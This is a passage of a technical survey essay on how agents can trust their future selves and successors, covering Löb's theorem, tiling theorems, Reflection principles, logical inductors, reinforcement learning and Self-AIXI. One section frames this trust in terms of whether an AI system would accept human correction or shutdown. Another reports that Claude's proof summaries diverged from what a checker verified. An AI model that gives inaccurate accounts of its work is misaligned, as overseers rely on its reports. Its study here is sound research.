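The agent that never presses its button resembles Eve, but it fails because it relies on a false prediction. Eve can predict her later choices correctly and still have reason to take the next piece. If the agent knew that it would never press the button later, it would see that pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. The reasoning that ruins Eve would save this agent, because pressing now is at least as good as waiting whatever its successors do. So the agent mainly needs a theory that doesn't prove false things about its successors, rather than a way to bind itself.

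A third character, Donald, makes a cruder mistake. Every evening, God offers him two extra days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. He always accepts, so he never leaves Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues fault him for considering each offer without asking which later offers he will accept. The agent with the button does consider its later choices, but it is wrong about what they will be.

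It is harder to decide whether Eve herself is blameless. The defence is convincing for adviser 37, who can't do anything about the others, but less so for a single person. If someone has to say "1" infinitely often to win a prize, and could make that more likely by forming an intention to do so, she is irrational not to form it, as Arntzenius and colleagues themselves say about a similar case. So Eve is blameless only if she lacks even this modest influence over herself, which most people have to some degree.

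The defence may also excuse too much. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, takes it to rest on the general claim that if a way of making decisions leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the disaster does not count against it. He argues that this claim has surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory, and that we should reject it. The case of the agent that paid $60 to exchange one box for another, when it could have had either for free, shows the difficulty. That agent would also have kept its money if it could have bound itself, but its payment still looks like a mistake. Eve's case does differ in that it requires infinitely many choices. If the penalty applied to anyone who took more than a million pieces, she would take a million and stop.

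### How much trust can a proof give?

*A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes basic trust in one's successors as necessary but tricky, because the strongest ways of providing it lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can lead to endless delay. Several designs avoid both failures, but each has another limitation.

| Design | Can it approve a successor? | Does it press the button? | Main limitation |
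|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC throughout | Not an equal one | Yes | Cannot delegate by the short argument |
| A theory that trusts itself | Yes | No | Inconsistent |
| T₇ down to T₀ | Seven times | Yes | Runs out, and gets weaker |
| Endless sequence, each theory proving the next sound | Yes | No | Proves falsehoods |
| Endless sequence, each theory proving the next consistent | Yes | Yes | Must rewrite itself at every step |
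| Model polymorphism | Yes, even an exact copy | Yes | Trusts the copy about only some of its goals |

Model polymorphism, in the last row, uses the fact that a successor acts later than the agent that approves it. According to *Vingean Reflection*, an agent of this kind can trust an exact copy of itself about future decisions, but not about the decision it faces now. Suppose the agent faces a hard decision and sees a copy in the same situation take action a. The agent can prove that the copy takes only actions the copy has proved safe. Taking the same action would save the agent a lot of effort, but it can't justify doing so.

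That limitation may be a good thing. A commenter objected that if an agent could trust its copies in this way, a reliable predictor could announce that the agent was about to take action a, whatever a was. The agent would infer that it must have proved that a was safe, and would therefore take it, though no one had checked. The post now specifies that the copy must have worked out its decision for itself. As with the button, a chain of agents can safely trust one another only if one of them eventually checks that the action is safe.

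For many goals, the more modest kinds of trust are enough. Fallenstein and Soares describe an endless sequence of theories in which each can trust the next about statements of a certain form. They show that an agent can restate "this option is at least as good as the default" in that form if it discounts the future and can compute its utility. Such an agent can therefore hand over an ordinary long project with rewards that shrink over time. The method doesn't work for a goal that the agent would be equally happy to achieve at any time, however far in the future.

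Other approaches change what the agent has to establish. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) models agents that have strong evidence for their beliefs but don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem can't be derived in the resulting logic, but belief in this sense is weaker than proof. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) keeps the proofs and puts a small, trusted checker outside the part of the system being changed. A person or a language model may propose any change to a program, with a proof that the change meets a stated policy, and the checker accepts or rejects it. In one example, the policy is that a change may add new meanings but not alter existing ones. The checker lets a programmer make (2 3 4) mean 2 × 3 × 4, because 1 + 2 is still 3 afterwards, but rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The policy can also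 change, but only with the approval of the level above.

Amin's system can modify itself repeatedly without losing the property that the policy protects. It doesn't have to prove that the checker is sound, because its users already trust it, much as mathematicians trust ZFC. An agent that must rely entirely on its own trust has no such outside support. It may do better to give up certainty, since Demski and colleagues note that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. However, Fallenstein and Soares mention an early probabilistic system that puts off pressing the button in almost the same way.

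## Can an agent trust future decisions that it cannot foresee?

An agent that stops requiring certainty no longer has to prove that its successor will always choose well, but it still needs some basis for relying on the successor. It usually can't work out what the successor will do, though that would be the simplest basis. For example, if a chess player already knew which move she would choose after an hour's thought, she wouldn't need to spend the hour thinking.

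Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made this a requirement, the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As Demski and colleagues state it, results about tiling must allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do. The agent has to base its trust on more abstract facts, such as what the successor wants and how it makes decisions. Airline passengers similarly trust a pilot because they know something about how pilots train, even though they have no idea what the pilot will do in a storm.

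### Deferring to one's future beliefs

One reason to leave a decision to a later self is that it will know more. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle, now called Reflection, about how present beliefs should relate to future ones:

P(H | my later probability for H will be r) = r

If a walker learned that on Friday she would be 80 percent sure of a dry Saturday, she should be 80 percent sure now. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes this as treating one's future self as an expert. Roughly, a person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. If the walker thinks she is equally likely to be 90 percent or 10 percent sure on Friday, she should be 50 percent sure today.

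Suppose a hill walk is worth 10 to her if Saturday is dry and nothing if it rains, while a museum is worth 4 either way. Deciding today, she would choose the hill, which is worth 5 on average. If she leaves the decision until Friday, she will choose the hill when she is 90 percent sure of dry weather and the museum when she is 10 percent sure. By Reflection, the hill will be worth 9 in the first case, so waiting is worth

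½ × 9 + ½ × 4 = 6.5

But suppose she knows that her forecast on Friday will come from last year's newspaper. The hill is then worth 5 whatever she believes on Friday, so waiting is worth only 4.5, and she should decide today. Whether an agent should leave a decision to its later self therefore depends on whether the later self's beliefs deserve this deference.

Van Fraassen supported Reflection with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds fair but that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 percent chance that tomorrow she will be 40 percent sure of H, but she now thinks H is 60 percent likely if that happens. A bookmaker sells her a £60 bet that pays £100 if H is true, and promises a refund if she does not become 40 percent sure. He also sells her a £5 bet that pays £10 if she does. If she becomes 40 percent sure, he buys the first bet back for £40, so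 she loses £20 on it, gains £5 on the second, and is down £15 overall. If she doesn't, he refunds the first bet and she loses the £5 she paid for the second.

According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, most philosophers still reject Reflection. In an example from David Christensen, someone is about to take a drug that will make her nearly certain she can fly. Reflection implies that she should be nearly certain of it now, but she shouldn't be. Forgetting causes a similar problem. A man who has just eaten spaghetti is sure that he did, but a year from now he will know only that he eats spaghetti about one evening in ten. Reflection implies that he should be only 10 percent sure tonight that he ate it.

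A bookmaker could take money from both of these people, but this doesn't show that their present beliefs are wrong. They should avoid betting later, just as Ulysses should avoid steering later. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses. Briggs points out that a similar Dutch book argument supports conditionalization, the standard rule for changing one's probabilities in response to evidence, so anyone who dismisses the argument for Reflection may seem to lose the one for conditionalization as well. One possible answer is that someone who *plans* to respond badly to evidence has a bad plan, while someone who expects to be drugged has only made a prediction.

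Philosophers have tried to save the principle by narrowing or reinterpreting it. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, applies it to learning and other favourable changes, and adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable ones. *Reflections on reflection* defends the principle using van Fraassen's view that stating one's probability is more like making a commitment than describing one's state of mind. Someone who says "I am 90 percent sure, but tomorrow I will be 50 percent sure for no reason" then sounds like someone who makes a promise and predicts he will break it. This explains why the remark is odd, but it doesn't help the woman who is about to take the drug decide what to believe.

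### Trusting one's own calculations

The walker changes her mind because she gets a new forecast, but the chess player changes hers just by thinking. Standard probability theory does not cover the chess player's case, because it assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows from what it believes.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes logical inductors, which are reasoners that learn by thinking. The paper treats the probability of a mathematical sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Traders, each an efficient computer program, look for shares with the wrong price. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

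A logical inductor can learn to assign high probability to theorems that follow a pattern long before it can prove each one. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved results from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy had good reason to trust the next one even if he could not prove it himself.

A logical inductor also has a version of Reflection. Its probability for a sentence today is approximately the average of the probabilities it expects to have later:

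P(φ) today ≈ expected value, today, of P(φ) later

An agent can satisfy this equation without trusting its later self. Suppose it gives φ a probability of 1/2 and expects that after more thought it will be certain of the wrong answer, giving φ probability 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. Its expected future probability is still 1/2, so it satisfies the equation, but it would be foolish to leave any decision that depends on φ to its later self.

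A better condition is that, on learning that it will later give φ a probability above p, the agent should now give φ a probability of at least about p. But even this is too strong, because of sentences like:

"Later, I will give this sentence a probability below 0.8."

If the agent learns that its later probability will be above 0.8, it knows that the sentence is false and should give it a probability near 0, not 0.8. Its present self can do better than its later self here because it has exact information about the later self's belief. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test of whether the later probability exceeds 0.8 with a measure that rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a narrow range. With this change, they prove that a logical inductor trusts its later beliefs. For sentences like the one above that refer to the inductor's probability on the same day, the probability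 it assigns gets closer and closer to 0.8.

This avoids the Löbian obstacle because a logical inductor only needs to be about as confident in its later conclusions as it expects its later self to be. It does not need to prove that it will be right. If its axioms are consistent, it also comes to expect that they will not produce a contradiction within any length of proof it can specify.

These results have two limits that matter for an agent with plans. They hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that the bounds on how long this takes are poor. They also concern only beliefs, since a logical inductor doesn't choose actions or even what to think about.

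### Trust as leaving the later self alone

Demski and colleagues define one agent-moment as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if earlier agent-moments with those properties trust later ones, even when they could remove those properties.

This definition depends on which changes are available, so it is weaker than the everyday idea of trust. An employer who thinks his manager is bad at her job, but has no better replacement, trusts her in this sense. The definition also applies between agents. Demski and colleagues want to use it to ask when people can justifiably trust an AI system, and when an AI system would be content to let people correct it or switch it off.

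Whether an agent trusts its future decisions can also serve as a test of its decision theory. Suppose an agent that follows causal decision theory learns that it will face Newcomb's problem next week, and that the predictor will examine it tomorrow. Today, it would like to turn itself into an agent that takes only the closed box, because this will cause the predictor to put £1,000,000 in that box. So it does not trust its later self to follow causal decision theory.

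Updateless agents already do what they would have wanted to commit to, so one would expect them to pass. To prove this, Demski and colleagues represent an agent by its policy and allow some of its actions to change how the policy responds to other observations. They assume that each such action has a double that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. For instance, a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to. The *effective policy* replaces every self-modifying action with its double and already includes the changes that the original actions would have made. It produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

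Their first assumption, policy fairness, is that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. An agent's expected utility may depend on whether it walks east, but not on which programming language it is written in. Some such assumption is necessary, since otherwise agents could lose utility simply for staying as they are. But it excludes some familiar cases, such as Kavka's billionaire, who pays a man for intending to drink a toxin, whether or not he later drinks it.

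UDT 1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that chooses a whole policy at once, then has a very short proof:

1. Take any policy that includes self-modification.
2. Its effective policy behaves in the same way without self-modification.
3. By policy fairness, the two have the same expected utility.
4. So no self-modifying policy is better than every policy without self-modification.

The agent may be indifferent to modifying itself, but it never strictly prefers to.

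Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 settles every choice in a single calculation, so the agent never has to trust a decision it hasn't yet made. Even if the agent repeats the calculation each time it has to act, it does no real reasoning about its other agent-moments. It leaves its later choices alone because it has already made them, but according to the Vingean principle, a realistic agent can't make its later choices in advance.

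### Trust between separate choices

UDT 1.0 is more promising because it chooses one action at a time and remains uncertain about the others. But it can go wrong, as when it pressed the red button because it expected its other press to be red. Such an agent would modify itself if that let it press green now and guarantee that its other press would be green too.

The first theorem about UDT 1.0 rules this out by assuming *policy coordination* in addition to policy fairness. Under policy coordination, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then each of its actions, considered alone, must also look at least as good as the agent's actual action. Suppose the agent rewires itself at some point. The effective version of its policy is exactly as good as the policy itself, so the harmless double must look at least as good as the rewiring. The agent therefore never strictly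 prefers to rewire itself.

The proof is valid, but the agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that it never falls into a coordination trap. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable". They wanted the agent to reach trust by thinking about how it makes decisions, so they proved another theorem from five narrower assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** A self-modifying action fixes exactly one other choice, and cannot fix it as a further self-modification.
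- **Fine-grained fairness.** Rewiring is worth exactly as much as performing its harmless double and making the other choice in the way the rewiring would have fixed.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** Consider the best combination of two actions. The agent expects to do at least as well if it knows only that its other choice will be "whichever action belongs to the best combination" as it would by picking that combination outright.
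- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the other action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best combination.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that each of its choices will be whatever UDT 1.0 recommends, though it need not know what that is.

Suppose a delivery robot decides in the morning whether to take a full or half load, and in the afternoon whether to drive north or south. The combinations have these expected utilities:

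| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Full load | 6 | 9 |
| Half load | 5 | 7 |

In the morning, the agent could also take a half load and rewire itself to drive north. The proof compares this option with the agent's ordinary ones through a chain of steps, and the value never falls from one step to the next.

| Option in the morning | Value | Why it is at least as good as the line above |
|---|---|---|
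| Take half and rewire itself to go north | 5 | |
| Take half, pretend to rewire itself, and go north | 5 | Fine-grained fairness |
| Take the best load, given that it will go north | 6 | It can now choose the load |
| Take the best combination of load and route | 9 | It can now choose the route as well |
| Take the best load, given that the route will be the one in the best combination | 9 | Faith in joint argmax |
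| Take the best load, given that the route will be the one that looks best by itself | 9 | Action coordination |
| Take the best load and decide the route later | 9 | Knowledge of the decision procedure |

The robot therefore has no reason to rewire itself. If the rewiring came with a full load and fixed the route as south, the value of rewiring would be 9, and the robot would be indifferent. In the last three lines, the robot identifies the route only by how it will choose it, as the Vingean principle requires, so it does not need to know that it will drive south.

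This theorem still depends heavily on action coordination. That assumption fails for the two buttons, where red looks best by itself but green belongs to the best combination, so the theorem doesn't help an agent that presses red either. An earlier version of the proof, in an appendix to Demski and colleagues' paper, needs an even less realistic assumption, that learning one of the agent's choices never changes which other choice is best. A traveller's choice to pack skis instead of a swimsuit violates this assumption because it changes which later choices are best.

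### How good will the next move be?

The weakest step is the one from 9 to 9 in the middle of the table. Suppose the robot values a full load and a southern route at 9, but has not yet worked out which route belongs to the best combination. It thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its calculation will come out as south and a 20 percent chance that it will come out as north. Taking a full load and deciding later then looks worth

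0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4

while rewiring itself to go south is worth 9. The robot will rewire itself, even though it would have driven south anyway. Faith in joint argmax excludes this case by requiring the robot to value its future choice at 9 or more before it knows what the choice will be.

Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be without knowing what it is. Suppose a player's best move is a sacrifice she hasn't noticed. If she studied it, she would give it a 90 percent chance of winning, but at a glance she puts her chances at 60 percent. Under the assumption, she should already give "the move I am going to choose" at least 90 percent. The agent doesn't have to foresee its choice, but it must judge the value of that choice as well as if it did. That is most of the work of choosing, so the authors admit that the assumption almost violates the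 Vingean principle.

The assumption also allows an agent to overestimate the value of its future choices. A robot that expects its afternoon choice to bring 12, when no combination is worth more than 9, still satisfies the assumption and does not modify itself. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions will therefore trust itself, but that trust may be mistaken.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness. The proof uses expectations about expectations, so the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. The existing framework for doing this without contradiction requires more computation than any real agent could perform. Demski and colleagues hope that a form of logical induction will help, but it is not obvious what would count as an observation for an agent that changes its mind by thinking. In unpublished work that they describe, Sam Eisenstat treats each new set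 of the agent's probabilities as the observation. The agent then needs probabilities for what its next set will be. It could meet Eisenstat's conditions by being certain that its probabilities will not change, but every change of mind would then have probability zero, so the conditions need an addition to rule this out.

### Earning trust by practice

Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, that no longer treats self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are certain. Instead, any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, as when a robot wades through a river.

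The draft *Tiling Without Omniscience* addresses faith in joint argmax. It first shows that a small failure of this assumption does little harm. If the agent undervalues its future choice by at most ε and the other assumptions hold, it prefers self-modification by at most ε. For the robot that expected 8.4 instead of 9, ε is 0.6.

The draft then lets the agent learn by facing the same pair of decisions repeatedly. The agent estimates the value of each combination and corrects its estimates as rewards come in. Under suitable conditions, the average of ε over all rounds so far tends to zero, so the agent no longer has to know the value of its best choice at the start.

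However, a low average can hide occasional lapses. Suppose ε is 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 in all the others. The average is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000, but the lapses never stop. If the agent can permanently rewire itself during any of them, a low average provides little reassurance.

The draft also needs something to replace the exact coordination in the original proof. One option is to assume *branch independence*, meaning that what the agent does at one decision is no evidence about what it does at the other, together with an earlier action that is best whatever the later one is. The draft gives an example of what can go wrong without independence:

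| | Later action X | Later action Y |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier action A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Earlier action B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B in both columns. But if choosing A is a sure sign that the agent will choose Y, and choosing B is a sure sign that it will choose X, then A looks worth 0.2 and B looks worth 0.8. Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Assuming that the two choices are independent removes the difficulty, but the assumption is strange because the same agent probably makes both choices in much the same way. It also removes the evidence that could lead UDT 1.0 to press green when it thought its two presses were likely to match.

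The draft describes two ways to do without independence. The agent can use its own estimates to check whether its earlier action is best whichever later action it takes, and rely on itself only where it is. However, the best course of action may not be among the cases that pass this check. Alternatively, the agent can commit to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely. It then learns the value of each combination, so the table needs no special pattern.

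That commitment suits a delivery robot better than a student choosing a degree, because it requires decisions that recur forever, values that stay the same on average, and an agent that can survive every combination it tries. The agent doesn't have to try irreversible self-modifications, because it can learn their value from harmless equivalents. But this assumes that a modification fixes only one other choice. The draft leaves open what happens when a successor learns and forms its own estimates. Demski and colleagues had already noted that an agent cannot learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because at any finite time it has seen only some of the consequences.

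Demski has since moved towards the question of when one learner should defer to another. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile from a research training programme, describes a model with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing progress in AI. In *What Comes With Cheap Math*, Demski reports that he and Anson Berns have been adapting philosophical results about deference to this setting. Claude, an AI system, writes the proofs, and a proof checker verifies them. Several times they found large gaps between Claude's summaries and what the checker had verified. The two-inductor model leaves out updateless choice and self-fulfilling prophecies, such as an agent giving up on a project because it expects to fail.

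## How do formal and learning agents model their own later actions?

The delivery robot in the tiling theorems knows how it will choose in the afternoon, even if it doesn't know which route it will take. A program that learns by trial and error usually starts without that knowledge. But to evaluate an action now, it needs to estimate the value of everything that follows, which depends on what it will do later. So every method for making a series of choices contains an assumption about the agent's later behaviour, often in a single term of a formula.

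### Walking past a cliff

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* shows how much this term can matter. In its example, an agent on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns has to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. It can move up, down, left or right. Each move earns −1, except that a move onto the cliff earns −100 and puts the agent back at the start. To keep learning, the agent explores by picking a move at random one time in ten. Otherwise it makes the move it currently rates best.

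Two standard methods, Q-learning and SARSA, both keep a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it makes move a in square s and then carries on. After each move, the agent receives a reward r, arrives in a new square s′, and corrects the entry by a fraction α of the error:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all moves a′) − Q(s, a)]

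SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the move a′ it actually makes next − Q(s, a)]

The discount factor γ is 1 here. Q-learning scores the new square as if the agent will make the best move from it. SARSA uses the move the agent really makes, even if that move is a random one. (The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action.)

Take a square just above the cliff, eight moves from the goal. With perfect play afterwards, moving right from there is worth −8, moving up or left is worth −10, and moving down is worth −113, which is −100 for the fall and −13 for the shortest route from the start. Q-learning therefore scores the square at −8. But an agent that explores will move right with probability 0.925 and make each of the other moves with probability 0.025. Even if it explored only on this one move, the square would be worth

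0.925 × (−8) + 0.025 × (−10 − 10 − 113) ≈ −10.7

SARSA's estimates include this risk, and the risk on all the later moves as well.

Q-learning learns the shortest path, which takes 13 moves along the edge of the cliff. SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid, which takes 17 moves if it follows the top row. But while both agents are still exploring, the Q-learning agent does worse. Its path has eleven squares from which a random move can send it over the cliff, so it falls on about one trip in four. In Sutton and Barto's experiment, its reward was roughly −50 a trip, compared with roughly −25 for the SARSA agent.

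Q-learning's path along the cliff would be the best one if the agent stopped exploring, and Sutton and Barto note that both Q-learning and SARSA end up with the shortest path if exploration gradually fades. Like a naive chooser, the Q-learning agent counts on later steps that it won't always take, while SARSA is closer to sophisticated choice. Possibilists and actualists could disagree about these two programs much as they do about Professor Procrastinate.

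### One act or a whole policy?

An agent's later actions can also be evidence about the world. In their 2015 paper on sequential decisions, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent whose model assigns probabilities to hidden facts, observations and the agent's own acts. The model has to give every act a nonzero probability, because the agent can't condition on an act it considers impossible. The agent therefore uses probabilities for its own acts, which Levi thinks a deliberating agent should do without.

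The agent values an act a after a history h by averaging over the next observation e:

V(h, a) = sum over e of P(e) × [u(e) + value of what follows]

The agent works out its later actions with the same formula it uses for its current one, so it never counts on an action it would not choose when the time came. Everitt and colleagues define three theories, which differ in how they calculate P(e).

| Theory | Probability of the next observation |
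|---|---|
| Action-evidential | Given the history and the next act |
| Policy-evidential | Given the history, the next act and the whole later policy |
| Causal | Given the history, if something outside the model set the next act |

There is only one causal theory, because setting the later acts from outside would reveal nothing about earlier observations.

The two evidential theories disagree in this example. Half of all agents carry a parasite. An agent can pay 4 to see a doctor, who will cure any infection. An infected agent that stays away loses 10. An agent that stays away may also meet a kitten, and stroking it is worth 1. Healthy agents always meet one, but infected agents meet one only a fifth of the time. Infected agents that meet a kitten stroke it 80 percent of the time, and healthy ones 20 percent. Both kinds of evidential agent would leave a kitten alone, because stroking it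 would be a sign of infection.

Suppose 100 agents stay away from the doctor. The policy in question is to stay away and then leave any kitten alone.

| | Number of agents | Number whose acts match the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, no kitten | 40 | 20 |
| Infected, meets a kitten | 10 | 2 |
| Healthy, meets a kitten | 50 | 40 |

An action-evidential agent learns nothing from staying away from the doctor. It expects a 40 percent chance of meeting no kitten, in which case it is certainly infected. If it meets one and leaves it alone, its chance of infection is 2 in 42. Staying away is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (2/42) × (−10), or about −4.3, so it sees the doctor, which is worth −4. A policy-evidential agent considers only the 62 agents in the last column. Since 22 of them are infected, it values staying away at about −3.5 and doesn't go. This is a mistake, because following the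 policy doesn't cure an infection. Half of the agents that follow the policy are infected whatever they believe, so they lose 5 on average.

The −3.5 for staying away from the doctor depends on an idle choice in the model. Every agent must act twice, so the 40 agents that meet no kitten to stroke still choose between "yes" and "no", and half of them happen to pick "no", as the policy does. Without the idle choice, all 40 would match the policy. Then 42 of the 82 matching agents would be infected, staying away would be worth −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor. Everitt and colleagues explain that this agent treats the fact that it *would* leave a kitten alone as a sign of health, but that doesn't quite account for the −3.5.

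Suppose instead that we count how every agent would treat a kitten if it met one. Then 10 of the 50 infected agents and 40 of the 50 healthy ones would leave it alone, which gives staying away a value of −2. That fits the explanation, which is about agents' dispositions, but the formula is a different calculation because it conditions on what agents do.

The idle choice also weakens Everitt and colleagues' reply to an objection. The objection is that a policy-evidential agent could make bad news look unlikely by planning to respond to it with some very improbable act. They answer that most such plans would fail, because the agent wouldn't want to carry out the act when the time came. That is true if the act would leave the agent worse off. But if agents without a kitten picked "no" only 1 percent of the time, a plan to pick "no" would lose the agent nothing and would make staying away look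 worth −0.6.

The requirement that the agent must be willing to carry out its later acts also matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look into the closed box before it chooses. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and the agent's policy is to look and then take only the closed box, whatever is in it. This policy is worth $990,000 by the policy-evidential formula, the same as not looking, but $500,000 by the action-evidential formula, because looking is no evidence about the prediction. An agent using either formula won't look, though, because once it had seen $1,000,000 in the box, it would take both boxes for the extra $1,000. An updateless agent could look and still keep to the policy. So policy-evidential theory uses the whole policy as evidence, but it doesn't let the agent choose the policy as a whole.

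### Learning a model of oneself

In 2000 Hutter defined AIXI, an ideal agent whose calculations no computer could carry out. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to simpler programs, and revises the weights as it makes observations. It then takes the first action in the best possible course of action for the rest of time. Like Q-learning, it assumes that it will choose perfectly from the next step on.

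Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, does much less planning. It also has hypotheses about which policy it is following, and it learns which are right by observing its own actions. Its self-model is the weighted average of these hypotheses. At each step, it picks the action that would be best if all its later actions came from the self-model. This is closer to SARSA, because the agent values later steps by the actions it expects to take.

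*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains how such an agent could do as well as AIXI. At first, the agent improves only its present act and assumes its later acts will be whatever its self-model predicts. As it keeps doing this, the self-model learns to predict these improvements. Improving on that prediction is then like planning two steps ahead, and each further round is like planning another step.

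In the original two-step project, suppose the self-model assigns a probability of 0.5 to finishing. The agent then values starting at 1.5, so it starts. At the second step it finishes, because finishing is better than quitting, and the self-model's estimate of that probability rises. After enough projects, the agent values starting at nearly 5, having learned to rely on itself without ever planning more than one step.

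### Can the self-model include its own user?

The self-model is guaranteed to learn this only if its hypotheses include the agent's real policy or can approximate it closely enough. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to meet because the policy depends on the self-model. Adding the policy to the hypotheses changes the self-model, and the agent may then follow a new policy that isn't among them. Catt and colleagues assumed that a suitable set of hypotheses exists, but they did not construct one.

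Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct one with a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Will this program output 1 with a probability above p?", even about programs that consult the same oracle. The oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p, which avoids contradictions. Suppose a program asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always said yes, the program would never output 1, and if it always said no, the program always would, so the oracle would be wrong either way. If it says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and neither answer is wrong.

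Wyeth and colleagues prove that if the self-model covers every policy that a program with such an oracle can produce, then it covers a Self-AIXI policy too. Their first theorem assumes that a computer can calculate the agent's predictions about its environment to any desired precision. The second lets the environment use the oracle as well. Nobody could build the oracle, but some versions are limit-computable, which means a program can output guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although it can't determine when they have settled.

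They also correct the original definition, whose formula for the value of an act did not update the self-model on that act. In the earlier example of finishers and quitters, an agent using the original formula would decline the project, but one using the corrected formula would start it. Wyeth and colleagues describe the first agent as a kind of one-step causal decision theorist and the second as evidential.

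But even the corrected agent's acts are evidence only about itself, because it keeps its hypotheses about its policy separate from those about its environment. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two kinds of hypotheses in their "embedded" agents, which they base on action-evidential theory. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, so an act can be evidence about anything in that universe. In the parasite example, an embedded agent that knew the statistics would leave the kitten alone, while Self-AIXI would stroke it.

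The difference matters most when an agent meets a copy of itself. Suppose they play a prisoner's dilemma in which both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent thinks the copy will match its choice with probability m, whatever it chooses, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m. It should cooperate if m is more than 3/4. An agent with separate hypotheses could reach the same conclusion, but only by believing its choice *causes* the copy's choice. The red and green buttons pose a similar problem, except that the agent's other press takes the place of the copy's choice.

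Meulemans and colleagues also solve the grain-of-truth problem for embedded agents, once with a reflective oracle and once with a new oracle that answers questions about the agents' own predictions. Agents can ask the new oracle only a limited number of questions before each action, so they have to approximate.

### Self-models that stay wrong

A grain of truth ensures that an agent learns to predict what it actually does, but not what it would have done after an act it never tries. Suppose the self-model in the two-step project gives finishing a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5. The agent then values starting at −0.6, so it declines. It would have finished, because finishing is better by 7 at the second step, but it never observes this. It will keep declining the project, however often someone offers it, unless what it learns from its other choices improves the self-model.

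Catt and colleagues therefore needed a further condition to prove that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI. The agent's shortfall is the difference between the best possible value and the value of doing what the self-model predicts. From some point on, the largest average shortfall that any next act would produce must be less than 1/γ times the average shortfall after the act the agent actually takes (about 1.11 times if γ is 0.9). A single offer of the project shows how the condition can fail. After starting, the best possible value is 7 and the value of doing what the self-model predicts is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, so the shortfall is 5.6. After declining, which is what the agent actually does, the shortfall is 0, and 5.6 is not less than 1/γ times 0.

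Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition would hold for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues leave the condition aside, noting that nobody had shown it to hold for any set. Meulemans and colleagues disprove the conjecture. They consider agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and use the self-model after that, including Self-AIXI, which plans only one step. For any such number, there is a computable environment in which the agent never learns to act as well as it could by its own beliefs, even though its hypotheses include the truth. For the proof, they also choose how to measure the simplicity of programs, which determines which hypotheses get the most weight at the start. So the theorem doesn't show that every such agent fails, and a better choice of starting weights might avoid the problem.

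Planning two steps ahead would be enough for the little project, since the agent would see that finishing is its best action at the second step. It could still fail at a longer project. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents avoid this failure if the number of steps they plan ahead grows without limit and any errors in their calculations shrink to zero. But this requires much of the planning that Self-AIXI was meant to avoid.

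Even these agents do only what they believe is best. If an agent is convinced that some untried act would be a disaster, it won't try the act and so won't find out whether it is right. Meulemans and colleagues show that suitable beliefs about what would happen if the agent departed from its policy can justify any deterministic policy. They suggest that agents may need to explore more than they calculate is best.

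### Treating later choices as fixed

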